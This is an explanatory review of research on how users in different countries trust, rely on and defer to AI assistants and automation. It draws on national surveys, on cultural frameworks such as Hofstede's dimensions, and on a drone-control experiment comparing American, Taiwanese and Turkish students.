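# Cultural variation in how users grant AI assistants trust and authority

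## What trust, reliance and culture mean in this research

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions and give advice in ordinary language. People in many countries now ask them about work, money, health and personal problems. Researchers want to know how far users act on the answers, whether this differs between countries or languages, and whether culture is the reason for any differences. The research draws on cross-cultural psychology and on human factors, the study of how people work with machines.

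Human factors researchers began studying trust because operators made serious mistakes, both by trusting automation too much and by trusting it too little. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See that most later work starts from, describes airline pilots who did not take back control while the autopilot crashed their Airbus A320. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty let a faulty navigation system carry them off course for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. Some paper mill operators rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. Chien, Lewis and colleagues point out in *The Effect of Culture on Trust in Automation* that almost all the experiments that followed used Western participants, mostly American. Lee and See had already cautioned that findings from one culture might need checking in another.

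### Trust, and the things people do with or without it

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the person is uncertain and vulnerable. Suppose a woman has a fever at night and a box of tablets with no leaflet. She thinks the right dose is 400 mg but isn't sure, so she asks an assistant, and it recommends 600 mg. She is uncertain because she can't work out the dose herself, and vulnerable because a wrong dose could harm her. Her trust is her attitude that the assistant will help her get the dose right.

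Reliance is acting on the system's output, whatever one thinks of it. If she takes 600 mg, she has relied on the assistant. Lee and See treat trust as an attitude, one link in a chain that runs from beliefs to attitudes to intentions to behavior, and other things can intervene at each link. She may have little trust in the assistant but follow it because every pharmacy is closed, or trust it completely but take 400 mg because that is all she has left. Some other researchers define trust as a willingness to make oneself vulnerable, and a few as the resulting behavior, so two questionnaires with "trust" in the title may not measure the same thing.

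Overreliance is acting on an output that is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting one that is right. Suppose a user thinks the correct dose is 400 mg and the assistant says 600 mg. She overrelies if she accepts 600 when 400 is correct, and underrelies if she stays with 400 when 600 is correct. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) insist that overreliance is a behavior, not a feeling about the machine. They also count handing over a task that one should have kept. This is harder to measure, and most experiments leave it out.

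Deference means giving up or changing one's own judgment because the AI judged otherwise. The woman defers when she abandons her own figure of 400 mg for the assistant's 600. If she had started with no idea of the dose, she could have relied on the assistant without deferring to it, because she would have had no judgment to give up. Deference can be sensible. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* describes automation bias, a term used by human factors researchers, as deferring even though contradictory evidence is available. The woman would show this bias if she found the leaflet, read "400 mg" and took 600 anyway.

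Disclosure is telling the assistant personal or sensitive information. To get a useful answer, the woman might mention that she is pregnant or that she takes an antidepressant. She could disclose both facts and ignore the advice, or follow the advice without disclosing either. Disclosure also carries a different kind of risk, which is what the company does with her information. Lee and See argue that trust rests on a system's performance (how well it does the job), its process (how it works) and its purpose (why its designers built it). A user can think highly of an assistant's performance and still doubt the purposes of the firm behind it. So there is no reason to expect people to confide readily in AI in countries where they readily follow its advice.

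Whether more trust is better depends on how reliable the system is. Trust is calibrated when it rises and falls with that reliability. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the system's capabilities overtrust, and trust that falls short of them distrust. They add that trust can be more or less specific. An assistant might be dependable on common painkillers but poor on drug interactions. A user who trusts it equally on both has badly calibrated trust, even if her average trust is about right.

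In *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026), 199 participants answered six difficult multiple-choice questions with a chatbot that gave each person three right answers and three wrong ones. They were free to check elsewhere. When the chatbot was right, a participant one standard deviation higher in general trust towards chatbots had about 1.7 times the odds of answering correctly. When it was wrong, the odds were about 0.7 times as high. Over all six questions, trust had no detectable relation to accuracy. Participants filled in the trust questionnaire after the task, so their experience with the chatbot may have influenced their questionnaire responses, but the pattern is what one would expect if more trusting people agree with the chatbot more often, whether it is right or wrong.

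Whether people checked also depended more on the person than on the question. Of the 199 people, 82 opened ordinary web pages for every question and 63 never did. People with higher trust were much less likely to open one.

### Measuring reliance

Most behavioral measures come from a procedure that psychologists developed to study advice between people. A participant makes a judgment, sees advice, and then makes a final judgment.

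The crudest measure of reliance is the share of a user's final answers that match the AI's. But people often agree with an AI because they already had the same answer. The switch fraction excludes those cases. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines it as the number of decisions a user switched to agree with the system, divided by the number on which the two initially disagreed. Suppose a nurse and an assistant each answer ten dosing questions. They agree on six at first, and the nurse switches to the assistant's answer on one of the other four. Her final answers match the assistant's 70 percent of the time, but her switch fraction is 25 percent.

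For numerical answers researchers use the weight of advice:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}}$$

The woman with the fever starts at 400 mg and the assistant recommends 600. Suppose she settles on 550. She has moved 150 mg out of a possible 200, so her weight of advice is 0.75. A value of 0 would mean she ignored the assistant, and 1 would mean she adopted its figure.

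The formula does not include the correct dose. If that dose is 600 mg, she has cut her error from 200 mg to 50 mg and would have done better with a weight of 1. If it is 400 mg, her first answer was right and following the assistant's advice has moved her 150 mg away from it. Her weight of advice is 0.75 in both cases, but she has overrelied only in the second.

People can give an algorithm's advice more weight than other people's and still rely on it too little. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) asked 202 people to guess a person's weight from a photograph and gave them all the same advice, 163 pounds. Those who believed the advice came from an algorithm gave it an average weight of 0.45 in their final estimates, against 0.30 among those who believed it came from other people. The person in the photograph weighed 164 pounds, so participants would have done better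 by following the advice more closely. People tend to move only 30 to 35 percent of the way towards advice from others, although they should generally move about halfway when the advice comes from a single randomly chosen adviser.

The measure has quirks that matter when comparing countries. When the first estimate is close to the advice, a small change can produce a large score. Someone who starts at 590 mg, hears 600 and ends at 620 gets a score of 3. Logg and colleagues therefore limited scores to the range from 0 to 1. The average also depends on whether it includes people who didn't change their answer. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), an experiment on pension investments, the mean score was 0.51 among participants who revised their choice and 0.41 when the 77 who changed nothing were included. Two countries could also have the same average if everyone in one moved a little and,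 in the other, half the people moved a lot and the rest didn't move at all.

To measure overreliance, a researcher has to know when the AI was wrong and count those cases separately. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) does this for cases where the user and the AI initially disagreed. It defines overreliance as the share of wrong recommendations that users switched to, and underreliance as the share of right ones that they didn't switch to. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) searched for peer-reviewed experiments that measured appropriate reliance by objective behavior and found only 22 that met their criteria. They excluded studies that measured only agreement or switching.

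Even a combined score can mislead. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI was right on 75 percent of trials, and participants overrode about 28 percent of its correct advice and 39 percent of its incorrect advice. Richer displays raised the share of trials on which people relied appropriately from 61.8 to 66.9 percent, but only because people followed the AI more often. They got no better at telling good advice from bad. Similarly, if the AI is usually right, participants in a more compliant country could score higher than those elsewhere without being better at judging its advice.

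All these measures suit a machine that gives one answer at a time. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that they fit chatbots poorly, because a chatbot's influence builds up over several turns and its replies can be partly right. An assistant might give the woman the correct dose but the wrong interval between doses. If she follows the advice on the dose and ignores the advice on the interval, she has relied on the assistant well, but her response fits neither category in a simple count of acceptances and rejections.

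### Two ways of classifying cultures

The experiments on culture and automation mostly take their predictions from two classifications that psychologists designed to describe relations between people.

The older one comes from Geert Hofstede, a Dutch social psychologist who compared the answers of IBM employees in different countries between 1967 and 1973. It gives each country a score on several dimensions, three of which recur in research on machines. Power distance is how far the less powerful members of a society accept and expect unequal power. Uncertainty avoidance is how threatened people feel by unclear or unknown situations. Hofstede's website, *The 6D model of national culture*, defines individualism as "the extent to which people feel independent". Its opposite, collectivism, is the tendency to see oneself chiefly as a member of a close group.

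Chien and colleagues derive a prediction from each cultural dimension. Where power distance is high, people may see a machine as an authority and trust its suggestions quickly, but they should be slow to trust it again after it fails. Collectivists may also trust a machine quickly, if they see it as a helper, and regain that trust slowly after a failure. The researchers expect uncertainty avoidance to have an effect too, especially when a machine fails unpredictably, but they do not predict its direction. It could go either way, since someone who dislikes uncertainty might welcome a clear instruction about a dose or might refuse to take one from a source that is sometimes wrong.

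Leung and Cohen's *Within- and between-culture variation* (2011) set out the newer classification, which sorts cultures by the source of people's sense of their own worth. In dignity cultures, common in Western Europe and North America, worth comes from within, and people tend to trust others until given a reason not to. Chien and colleagues therefore predict that people in these cultures will trust machines quickly.

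In face cultures, common in East Asia, a person's worth depends on how others regard them within a stable hierarchy. Institutions hold people to their obligations, so people can cooperate smoothly without much personal trust. People in these cultures are predicted to rely heavily on a machine if their organization encourages its use, and to keep relying on it after it fails.

In honor cultures, which are common in the Middle East, the Mediterranean and Latin America, a person's worth depends on both their own regard for themselves and other people's regard for them, and they must defend it because hierarchies are unstable. People in these cultures are slow to trust and watch for betrayal, and the authors expect them to be as wary of machines. It is still an open question how well the honor label fits the societies it is applied to, and Vignoles et al. test this around the Mediterranean.

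The drone-control experiment by Chien and colleagues compared one country of each type. The table gives each country's scores on Hofstede's scale from 0 to 100.

| Country | Power distance | Uncertainty avoidance | Individualism | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 40 | 46 | 91 | Dignity |
| Taiwan | 58 | 69 | 17 | Face |
| Turkey | 66 | 85 | 37 | Honor |

The two classifications give opposite predictions for Turkey. It has the highest power distance of the three countries, so Turkish users should be the quickest to accept a machine they see as an authority. But it is also the honor culture, so they should be the slowest to trust. Chien and colleagues use the honor prediction for Turkey and reserve the power distance argument for Taiwan, which has lower power distance. Their predictions about trust after a failure are also in tension. When discussing Hofstede, they expect people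 in high power distance cultures to be slow to restore trust, but they later hypothesize that operators from face cultures will recover trust fastest because of high power distance.

This makes it rather too easy to explain results after the fact. Power distance could explain quick trust in Turkey and honor could explain slow trust, so a difference between Turkish and American participants is by itself weak evidence for either theory. Measuring the step between culture and trust would give better evidence, for example by asking participants whether they see the machine as an authority. It is far from obvious that people see chatbots this way. The woman with the fever may think of the assistant as something like a doctor or something like a servant, and respect for hierarchy would push her to defer to it only if she sees it as more like a doctor.

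### Country, language, group and personal values

Studies often use "culture" to describe differences between countries, but countries differ in many ways that are not cultural in any useful sense. If users in one country follow an assistant's dosing advice more often than users in another, the cause may be the distance to the nearest pharmacist, the price of a doctor's visit, or how long people have been using such assistants.

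Language usually changes along with country. *Relation between Trust Attitudes Toward Automation, Hofstede’s Cultural Dimensions, and Big Five*, a 2016 questionnaire study by Chien, Lewis and colleagues, used Chinese and Turkish versions of its scales in Taiwan and Turkey. This was reasonable, but a difference in scores may partly reflect the translation. Whether equal scores mean the same thing in each group is the problem of measurement invariance. An AI assistant may also answer differently in Turkish and in English, so users in different groups may be reacting in the same way to different advice.

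Groups within a country can differ as much as countries do. The 2016 study classifies the United States as a dignity culture but its southern region as an honor culture. Ethnic and religious communities also span national borders. Lee and See count even cohorts of workers as cultures, citing a finding that pilots, who were used to automation, trusted and relied on it more than students did.

Individuals also vary in how far they endorse or reject their culture's ideals, as Leung and Cohen stress. The 2016 study by Chien and colleagues shows how badly a national score can misrepresent participants' values. It measured the values of 120 students in each of the three countries directly. Hofstede's figures give Turkey the highest power distance and the United States the lowest uncertainty avoidance, but the Turkish students scored lowest on power distance and the American students highest on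 uncertainty avoidance. Students at one university don't represent a whole country, and Hofstede's data came from employees surveyed about half a century earlier. But many of these experiments recruit students, and a researcher who had assigned these students their country's published scores would have gotten both rankings backwards.

The same data show that a pattern among individuals need not match the pattern among countries. Turkish students who accepted unequal power more readily reported somewhat more trust in automation, as the argument from authority suggests. But the correlation was 0.21, which accounts for about 4 percent of the variation in trust, and the American and Taiwanese students showed no reliable link. Inferring a person's attitude from a national average is the ecological fallacy, and in these data even the direction of the difference between national averages depended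 on who filled in the questionnaire.

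## What national surveys show about stated trust in AI

National polls are far larger than the student samples common in cross-cultural experiments, and they are meant to represent the general adult population. In the newest polls, people in much of Asia are more favorable towards AI than people in Europe and the English-speaking countries. Results for individual countries are less consistent across polls, partly because the questions cover different things.

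### Which countries report high and low trust

The polling company Gallup and Microsoft are surveying attitudes to AI in 140 countries. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) covers the first 37. Gallup questioned about 1,000 people in each between April and July 2026, and in the median country 36 percent had a lot of trust in AI's answers, according to Begeek's *IA : aux États-Unis, même les usagers quotidiens restent inquiets* (2026). People who used AI daily were more trusting, especially in Singapore, Israel and China. In the United States, 45 percent of daily users had a lot of trust in AI's answers.

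Gallup scientist Pablo Diego-Rosell said that Gallup's question covered only whether people trust AI to provide accurate information (Gault, 2026, *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*). Someone could answer yes and still doubt that AI is safe, treats people fairly or protects their private data.

Ipsos (2026) asked people in 31 countries how trustworthy they find AI chatbots, as part of its regular survey of trust in various professions. On average, 23 percent called chatbots trustworthy and 40 percent called them untrustworthy. Doctors ranked highest, with 58 percent calling them trustworthy. A majority called chatbots untrustworthy in nine countries, all of them European or English-speaking.

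Pew Research Center asks how people feel about AI rather than whether they trust it. The News International's *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (2026) reports that Pew's 2026 survey reached more than 50,000 people in 37 countries between February and June. A median of 37 percent were more concerned than excited about AI, and 41 percent were equally concerned and excited. In a separate American survey in June, Pew found that 52 percent were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and only 9 percent were more excited. Lippert's *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (2026) reports that concern is especially widespread in high-income countries.

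Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) compiles existing survey data. One chart shows how many people in each of about 30 countries agreed with eight statements about AI in 2025. Agreement was very high in Indonesia and China and consistently among the lowest in Japan. Another chart compares trust in AI with deliberate use of it at work. India and Nigeria rank highest on both, while the Czech Republic, Slovakia and Germany are low.

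Some countries appear much more positive about AI on some survey questions than on others. In Pew's 2025 survey, South Korea and Israel were the only countries where concern did not outweigh excitement, according to the Economics Observatory. Yet in 2026, roughly seven in ten or more South Koreans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next two decades, a share similar to those in the United States and Australia. South Koreans may think that AI will be both useful and bad for employment.

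Survey results for Egypt are mixed. Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI*, based on a survey in 47 countries, lists Egypt among six emerging economies with consistently high trust and acceptance. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that positive feelings outweighed negative ones in 34 of the 37 countries in Gallup's survey. The exceptions were Egypt, Palestine and the United States. Diego-Rosell suggested to Gault that stressful living conditions may affect how people react to AI.

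The two surveys may also have reached different kinds of Egyptians. Melbourne's researchers used online panels, and two-thirds of their respondents across all countries used AI regularly, according to BusinessWorld's *Emerging economies lead the way in AI trust, survey shows*. ABC Color's *Estudio global revela optimismo hacia la IA* (2026) reports that an average of 57 percent of respondents in Gallup's survey had never used it. The surveys covered different sets of countries, but that difference is probably too small to explain such a large gap. People who join online panels are likely to be unusually familiar with AI, especially in countries where many others are offline.

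### Letting AI act as companion, adviser, teacher or doctor

General questions about trust don't show what people would let an AI do. *Who lets AI take over?* (Yankouskaya, Almourad and colleagues, 2026) analyzes four more specific questions from an online survey of internet users in 35 countries. The analysis includes the 30,994 people who completed at least half of the survey. Respondents rated their agreement, on a four-point scale, with statements about using AI in particular roles.

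| Role | What people would agree to | Average willing | Lowest and highest country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companion | Support in day-to-day tasks | 75.7% | 50.8% and 89.2% |
| Mental-health adviser | Talking through a minor problem | 60.6% | 33.0% and 85.9% |
| Teacher | Teaching one's child | 49.8% | 24.9% and 77.4% |
| Doctor | Diagnosing oneself | 45.3% | 25.6% and 71.3% |

The averages show a clear order, but the statements differ in more than the AI's role. The "companion" helps with daily tasks, so it sounds more like an assistant than a friend. The mental-health statement specifies a minor problem, while the diagnosis could concern anything, and a statement about an AI doctor looking at a mild rash might well have scored higher. The answers also date from July and August 2023, when the available assistants were much weaker and fewer people had tried one.

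Trust in online information was the best predictor of willingness. For the doctor, the predicted share of willing people rose from 30 percent at one standard deviation below average trust to 55 percent at one standard deviation above. The paper gives contradictory accounts of how this question was coded, but it interprets higher scores as more trust. Women were less willing than men in every role, with the largest gap for the doctor, at 35 against 49 percent. Optimism about the future had a smaller positive association with willingness. Loneliness was expected to matter most for the companion but made almost no difference there.

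After adjusting for all these predictors, the authors still found a gap of nearly 30 percentage points between the most and least willing countries. They infer that national context has an influence of its own. This is a gap between the two extremes of 35 countries, however, and it says little about how much country matters for a typical person. The published figures allow a rough estimate. On the log-odds scale that the model uses, country has a variance of 0.54 and the total variance works out at about 7.9:

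$$\frac{\text{variance between countries}}{\text{total variance}} \approx \frac{0.54}{7.9} \approx 0.07$$

Country accounts for about 7 percent of the variation in answers, while lasting differences between people in the same country that the predictors miss account for about 37 percent. After adjustment for a handful of personal characteristics, the 7 percent still includes the effects of national income, politics, experience with AI and any quirks of translation, so it is not a measure of culture.

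### Rival explanations for the gap between countries

National income alone can't explain why trust in AI differs between countries. In the Melbourne survey, three in five people in emerging economies trusted AI, compared with two in five in advanced economies. Nicole Gillespie, who led the survey, attributes this difference to the greater benefits and opportunities that AI offers people in emerging economies. But several rich countries are also trusting. Melbourne Business School lists Singapore, Israel, Norway and Switzerland as advanced economies with comparatively high trust, and its high-trust "emerging" group includes Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

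Age explains even less of the gap. Emerging economies tend to have younger populations, but the Melbourne researchers still found the difference after controlling for age and education. Young people are also not always more favorable toward AI. In Pew's 2026 survey, adults under 35 were more afraid than older people of losing jobs to AI in countries including Canada, Sweden, India and Indonesia.

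Experience with AI is a better-supported explanation. In Gallup's data, frequent users generally trust AI more and worry about it less. Trust can also change quickly within one country. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) records that ChatGPT and Gemini each gained 15.5 points in user share in Japan in a year, and that trust rose along with use. National culture presumably changed little in that time. Still, Diego-Rosell doesn't know whether using AI builds trust or trusting people use it more.

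Using AI also doesn't reassure people equally in every country. In the United States, 68 percent of daily users were worried about AI, only slightly fewer than the 74 percent of all Americans who were. Canada and China have similar shares of daily users, at 29 and 35 percent, but most Canadians who know about AI are worried about it, while most people in China expect it to help their country.

People who trust their institutions may extend that trust to AI. According to figures published by ISCA, a professional body for accountants in Singapore, 81 percent of Singaporeans and 76 percent of Indonesians trust their government to regulate AI responsibly, compared with only 31 percent of Americans. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* reports a similar spread for 2025, from 89 percent in India to 22 percent in Greece. It would be reasonable for people to worry less about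 a technology they expect their government to control.

A general readiness to trust people explains the survey results less well. Ipsos subtracts the share of untrustworthy ratings from the share of trustworthy ones across all the professions it covers, and ranks countries by the result. India, Malaysia and Thailand come first, as this explanation would predict. But New Zealand and the Netherlands also rank among the more trusting countries, and Gallup finds both near the top for worry about AI. Conversely, every Latin American country in the Ipsos survey has a negative score, yet Morning Consult reports that people who trust AI in South America outnumber those who distrust it by about 50 percentage points, similar to the margins in Africa and Asia.

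### Democracy and individualism

Kiss and Rosa-García (2025), in *Democracy and AI Acceptance*, tested politics and culture together. They compared national averages from the Melbourne survey, which covered 48,340 adults between November 2024 and January 2025, with the Economist Intelligence Unit's democracy index, which runs from 0 to 10. More democratic countries scored lower on acceptance of AI, on how trustworthy people thought it was, and on trust. A country one point higher on the index had an average trust score 0.18 points lower. Democracy on its own accounted for 47 percent of the differences in trust between countries.

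The paper suggests that people who are used to authorities not explaining their decisions may mind less when an AI can't explain itself. National averages can't establish this, because people under an authoritarian government that promotes AI might also hesitate to criticize AI in a questionnaire, or might have heard mostly good things about it.

The association shrinks after adjusting for age, sex, education, national income, and people's knowledge of AI and training in using it. People in less democratic countries still accept AI more and see it as more trustworthy, but the estimate for trust itself falls from 0.18 to 0.04 points and is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

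A separate analysis covers the 42 countries with an individualism score. When the model includes only democracy and individualism, both are negatively associated with trust, by 0.44 standard deviations for democracy and 0.51 for individualism. So democracies report less trust in AI than their individualism alone would predict. But after adjustment for income and demographics, individualism remains a significant predictor of trust and democracy doesn't. Once knowledge of AI is added, neither is significant. The abstract's claim that the results hold after accounting for culture is right for acceptance and perceived trustworthiness but too strong for trust.

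I would not read much into whether democracy or individualism is the stronger predictor. Forty-two countries are few for a model with this many predictors, and rich countries tend to be both democratic and individualist. The democracy index also partly measures culture, since political culture is one of its five components.

The survey's seven-item trust scale is also a problem because it mixes trust with people's willingness to rely on information from an AI and to share information about themselves with one. A person can have one of these without the others.

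### When equal scores mean different things

People in different countries often use answer scales differently, which can distort all these comparisons. Some people tend to agree with whatever statement they read, perhaps from courtesy, and others avoid the ends of a scale. Psychologists call these habits response styles.

Suppose that 40 percent of people in each of two countries would let an AI diagnose them, and a survey asks whether they would. In the first country, everyone answers truthfully. In the second, a quarter of those who would refuse say yes because disagreeing feels rude. The survey then finds 40 percent willing in the first country and 55 percent in the second, and a researcher might well attribute the 15-point gap to deference to authority.

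Differences between countries in the Stanford chart may partly reflect how readily people agree with survey statements. Japan is consistently among the lowest in agreement with the chart's eight statements, which cover nervousness about AI as well as excitement and trust. People in Japan may have weak feelings about AI of every kind, or they may be slow to agree with statements. The study of 35 countries has the same problem because its four statements all favor AI, so someone who habitually agrees would appear willing to delegate everything. Pew's question is better because people must choose between concern and excitement, although the "equally" option may attract those who prefer the middle.

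Comparing answers within a country also helps, for example by measuring how far trust in chatbots falls below trust in doctors. If people in India rate almost every profession as trustworthy, a high rating for chatbots there means less than it would in Poland, which is near the bottom of the Ipsos ranking.

Response styles are only one threat to measurement invariance. Researchers who use several questions to measure trust usually assume that each answer depends on it like this:

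$$\text{answer} = \text{starting level} + \text{slope} \times \text{trust} + \text{error}$$

National averages can be compared fairly only if the relationship between trust and survey answers has the same starting level and slope in every country. For example, people who must enter an identity number to book a train may find sharing data unremarkable. On the question about sharing personal information with an AI, they may therefore answer one point higher than equally trusting people elsewhere. This difference in starting level makes their country look more trusting than it is. If the slope also differs, the size of the error depends on the level of trust.

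Researchers can test for this by fitting the model in each country and checking whether its estimates match. Kiss and Rosa-García note that the Melbourne scales have high internal consistency, meaning that a person's answers to the different questions are correlated, but the answers could be perfectly correlated in two countries with different starting levels. Yankouskaya and colleagues found that a single factor fits their four statements well in the pooled data, which doesn't establish that it works the same way in each country. A single question, such as the Ipsos rating of chatbots, can't be tested this way.

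The word "AI" may make survey answers harder to compare. Gallup methodologists Lau and Nugroho point out in *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI* that awareness and use of AI vary so much that a question may be clear in one country and confusing in another. Someone who uses a chatbot every day and someone who has only seen films about robots can both tick "a lot of trust" and mean different things.

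### From national averages to individuals

Even a perfectly accurate national score would be a poor guide to any particular user. *Does Country Equate with Culture?* (Taras, Steel and Kirkman, 2016) combined 558 studies that used Hofstede's framework and estimated that about 80 percent of the variation in cultural values lies within countries rather than between them.

This leaves considerable overlap between countries. Suppose one country scores a standard deviation above the international average on acceptance of unequal power, and another scores a standard deviation below it. If values follow a bell curve in both, a random person from the lower-scoring country will accept unequal power more readily than a random person from the higher-scoring one about one time in four. An assistant that treated every user from the lower-scoring country as less deferential would often be wrong.

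Hofstede's scores have further weaknesses. Brendan McSweeney argued in 2002 that employees of one company cannot represent a nation, and that some of the samples were tiny. In Pakistan, the two rounds of the survey covered 37 and 70 people. Hofstede replied that he needed only the differences between countries, and that comparing people who did similar work for the same employer was a good way to isolate those differences. This is a fair defense of using the scores as a rough ranking of countries, but not of using them to describe the people who live there.

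Readers of Gallup's data could easily commit the ecological fallacy, which is inferring something about individuals from patterns among groups. Gault reports that people in wealthy countries with many daily AI users tended to be more fearful about the future. Among individuals, however, frequent users tend to worry less, so a government that looked only at the national figures might wrongly conclude that using AI makes people afraid. The democracy finding also concerns countries, and it gives no reason to think that a person who values democracy will trust a chatbot less than a neighbor who doesn't.

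### What people say and what they do

Stated trust is somewhat related to behavior. People in countries with higher trust in AI also tend to use it more at work, and frequent users trust it more. A company predicting where people will try a new assistant could reasonably look at these polls.

Many people use AI without trusting it. In the Melbourne survey, 58 percent of respondents considered AI untrustworthy, although two-thirds used it regularly. Microsoft estimated that 44.6 percent of working-age people in Ireland and 28.3 percent in the United States used AI in 2025, according to Nation Thailand's *UAE tops world for generative AI use as Singapore follows close behind*. People in both countries were among the most worried in Gallup's survey.

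Polls are an even weaker guide to overreliance, because overreliance depends on whether the AI was wrong. At best, polls ask people about their own mistakes. According to Human Resources Online, 56 percent of employees in the 47-country survey admitted to errors at work after relying on AI without checking its output. That figure excludes errors they never noticed, and people who check more carefully will find more errors to admit. A country where many people admit errors might therefore have more careless users or more careful ones. Low stated trust doesn't guarantee caution either. In the drone-control experiment, the Turkish participants reported low trust but overrelied heavily on the automation.

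## Drone operators in the United States, Taiwan and Turkey

Chien and colleagues published the main results of their drone-control experiment in November 2018, four years before ChatGPT came out. The automation, which showed colored alarms but couldn't explain them, was much simpler than an AI assistant. But the researchers recorded what people did as well as what they said, and they knew on every trial whether the automation was right, so they could count overreliance directly.

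The participants were 120 students from each of three universities: the University of Pittsburgh, National Chengchi University in Taiwan and Özyeğin University in Turkey. All had gone to school in the country they represented, and none had supervised drones before.

### The task

Each student supervised five simulated drones that flew along planned paths to their targets. The student had to keep the drones away from each other and from danger zones. Whenever a drone reached a target area, a blurry picture of the ground appeared, and the student also had to decide whether it contained a particular enemy target.

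A target finder marked the picture first. A red border, with a box around the suspicious object, meant a target was likely. A yellow border and box meant a target was less certain. A green border without a box meant there was probably no target. The student could press "Hit" to attack or "Safe" to move on. Pressing "Check" before deciding brought up a sharper picture after a three-second delay, during which the other drones kept flying. After each decision, the screen showed whether it was correct.

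The researchers varied the accuracy of the yellow alarms and the speed of the drones. Yellow alarms were right 80 percent of the time for half the students and 20 percent of the time for the other half. Red and green signals were right 80 percent of the time for everyone. Each student completed two ten-minute sessions, and the drones flew twice as fast in one of them, so pictures arrived more often.

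Before the sessions, students had 20 minutes of training and heard that the automation was fairly but not perfectly reliable. They filled in a trust questionnaire before the training and another after each session.

### What the students said about trust

On a five-point scale, initial trust in automation averaged 3.69 among the American students, 3.48 among the Taiwanese and 3.26 among the Turkish. Chien and colleagues had predicted that the Americans, as members of a dignity culture, would score highest.

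The questionnaire is one of the project's main products. *The Influence of Cultural Factors on Trust in Automation* (Chien, 2016), a doctoral dissertation on the same experiment, describes its development. Chien began with 110 statements from earlier questionnaires and tested them on online workers, then on 311 people in the three countries. The final version has nine statements about automation in general and nine about a particular system the person has just used. Chien, Lewis and colleagues (2015) also tested an earlier version on Germans, in *Cross-Country Validation of a Cultural Scale in Measuring Trust in Automation*.

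In this experiment, the nine general statements were all about smartphones. Three concerned work performance, three the quality of the phone's information, and three its usefulness in demanding situations. The American and Turkish students differed by 0.95 points on information quality, which accounts for about three-quarters of the overall gap. They differed by only 0.05 points on work performance and 0.28 on usefulness in demanding situations.

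Chien and colleagues suggest that the low Turkish scores on these statements may reflect a lack of faith in institutions, which they consider typical of honor cultures. The translation could be a more mundane explanation. The Turkish version uses *cep telefonu* (mobile phone), while the Chinese version specifies a smartphone. Turkish students may well have pictured a smartphone, but anyone who thought of a basic phone had good reason to doubt that it "provides sufficient information".

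Chien also tested the questionnaire for measurement invariance. Most statements had similar slopes in the three countries, but the tests didn't cover starting levels, so the dissertation's conclusion that researchers can compare total scores across cultures is too strong.

Still, the phone wording can't explain everything, because the Turkish students also gave lower ratings to the drone software after using it. Their trust averaged about 3.4 across the two automated aids in the experiment, compared with 3.7 in each of the other two groups.

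### The least trusting group checked least

The theory predicted that Turkish students, wary of betrayal, and Taiwanese students, used to monitoring by institutions, would check the target finder more closely than Americans. The table shows the results for the whole experiment.

| | United States | Taiwan | Turkey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial trust (1 to 5) | 3.69 | 3.48 | 3.26 |
| Checks per picture | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.42 |
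| Decisions that followed the target finder | 66% | 67% | 66% |
| Correct decisions | 82% | 80% | 76% |
| Followed it when it was wrong | 12% | 14% | 16% |
| Rejected it when it was right | 6% | 6% | 8% |

The Turkish students trusted the automated target finder least, but they also checked it least and followed it as often as the others did. Some earlier research had treated a lack of checking as a sign of trust. By that measure, the Turkish students would have appeared to trust the target finder most.

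This pattern is among three groups, though, and may not hold among individuals. In the chatbot experiment by Yazan and colleagues, the more trusting participants were less likely to check elsewhere. Both patterns could be real, since the more suspicious students within each country may have checked more while something else kept the Turkish average down.

The difference in checking was clearest among students with the more reliable target finder, where the Turkish group made 0.41 checks per picture, the American 0.47 and the Taiwanese 0.55. With the less reliable finder, whose yellow alarms were usually wrong, the three groups didn't differ by more than chance could explain.

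### What counts as overreliance here

In this task, overreliance is hard to separate from skill because each picture allows only two answers, hit or safe. A student who follows the finder when it is right, or rejects it when it is wrong, must have the correct answer, and every mistake is either overreliance or underreliance. The share of "appropriate" reliance therefore equals the share of correct decisions, and the published figures for the two are identical.

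The Turkish students' rates of overreliance and underreliance were both a third higher than the Americans', at 16 percent of decisions against 12 and 8 percent against 6. They seem to have been worse at telling good signals from bad ones, which is also how Chien and colleagues interpret the data. If they had only been too ready to obey the machine, they should have rejected fewer correct signals than the Americans did.

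A student who always agreed with the reliable target finder would have been right about 80 percent of the time. The Turkish students who used that version averaged 78 percent, slightly worse than if they had always followed it, so urging them to be more suspicious of it would not have helped much.

Chien and colleagues emphasized the decision immediately after the target finder's first error. In that decision, 45 percent of Turkish responses were overreliant, compared with 33 percent of American and 34 percent of Taiwanese responses. The researchers were surprised that all three groups overrelied more at this point than over the whole session.

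The published shares suggest that students overrelied more on these decisions partly because the finder was wrong more often. The Turkish students followed the finder on 62 percent of these decisions, wrongly on 45 percent and therefore rightly on 17 percent. Appropriate responses made up 39 percent, which leaves 22 percent for correct rejections. The finder was therefore wrong on about 67 percent of these decisions (45 plus 22). The same arithmetic gives about 63 percent for the Americans and 58 percent for the Taiwanese, but only around 40 percent for each group over the whole session.

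Dividing the overreliant decisions by the number of times the finder was wrong gives a fairer measure. After the first error, the Turkish students followed about 67 percent of the wrong signals, the Taiwanese 59 percent and the Americans 52 percent. Over the whole session, the figures were roughly 38, 34 and 30 percent. The Turkish rate is still the highest, but the gap with Taiwan is smaller than in the raw figures.

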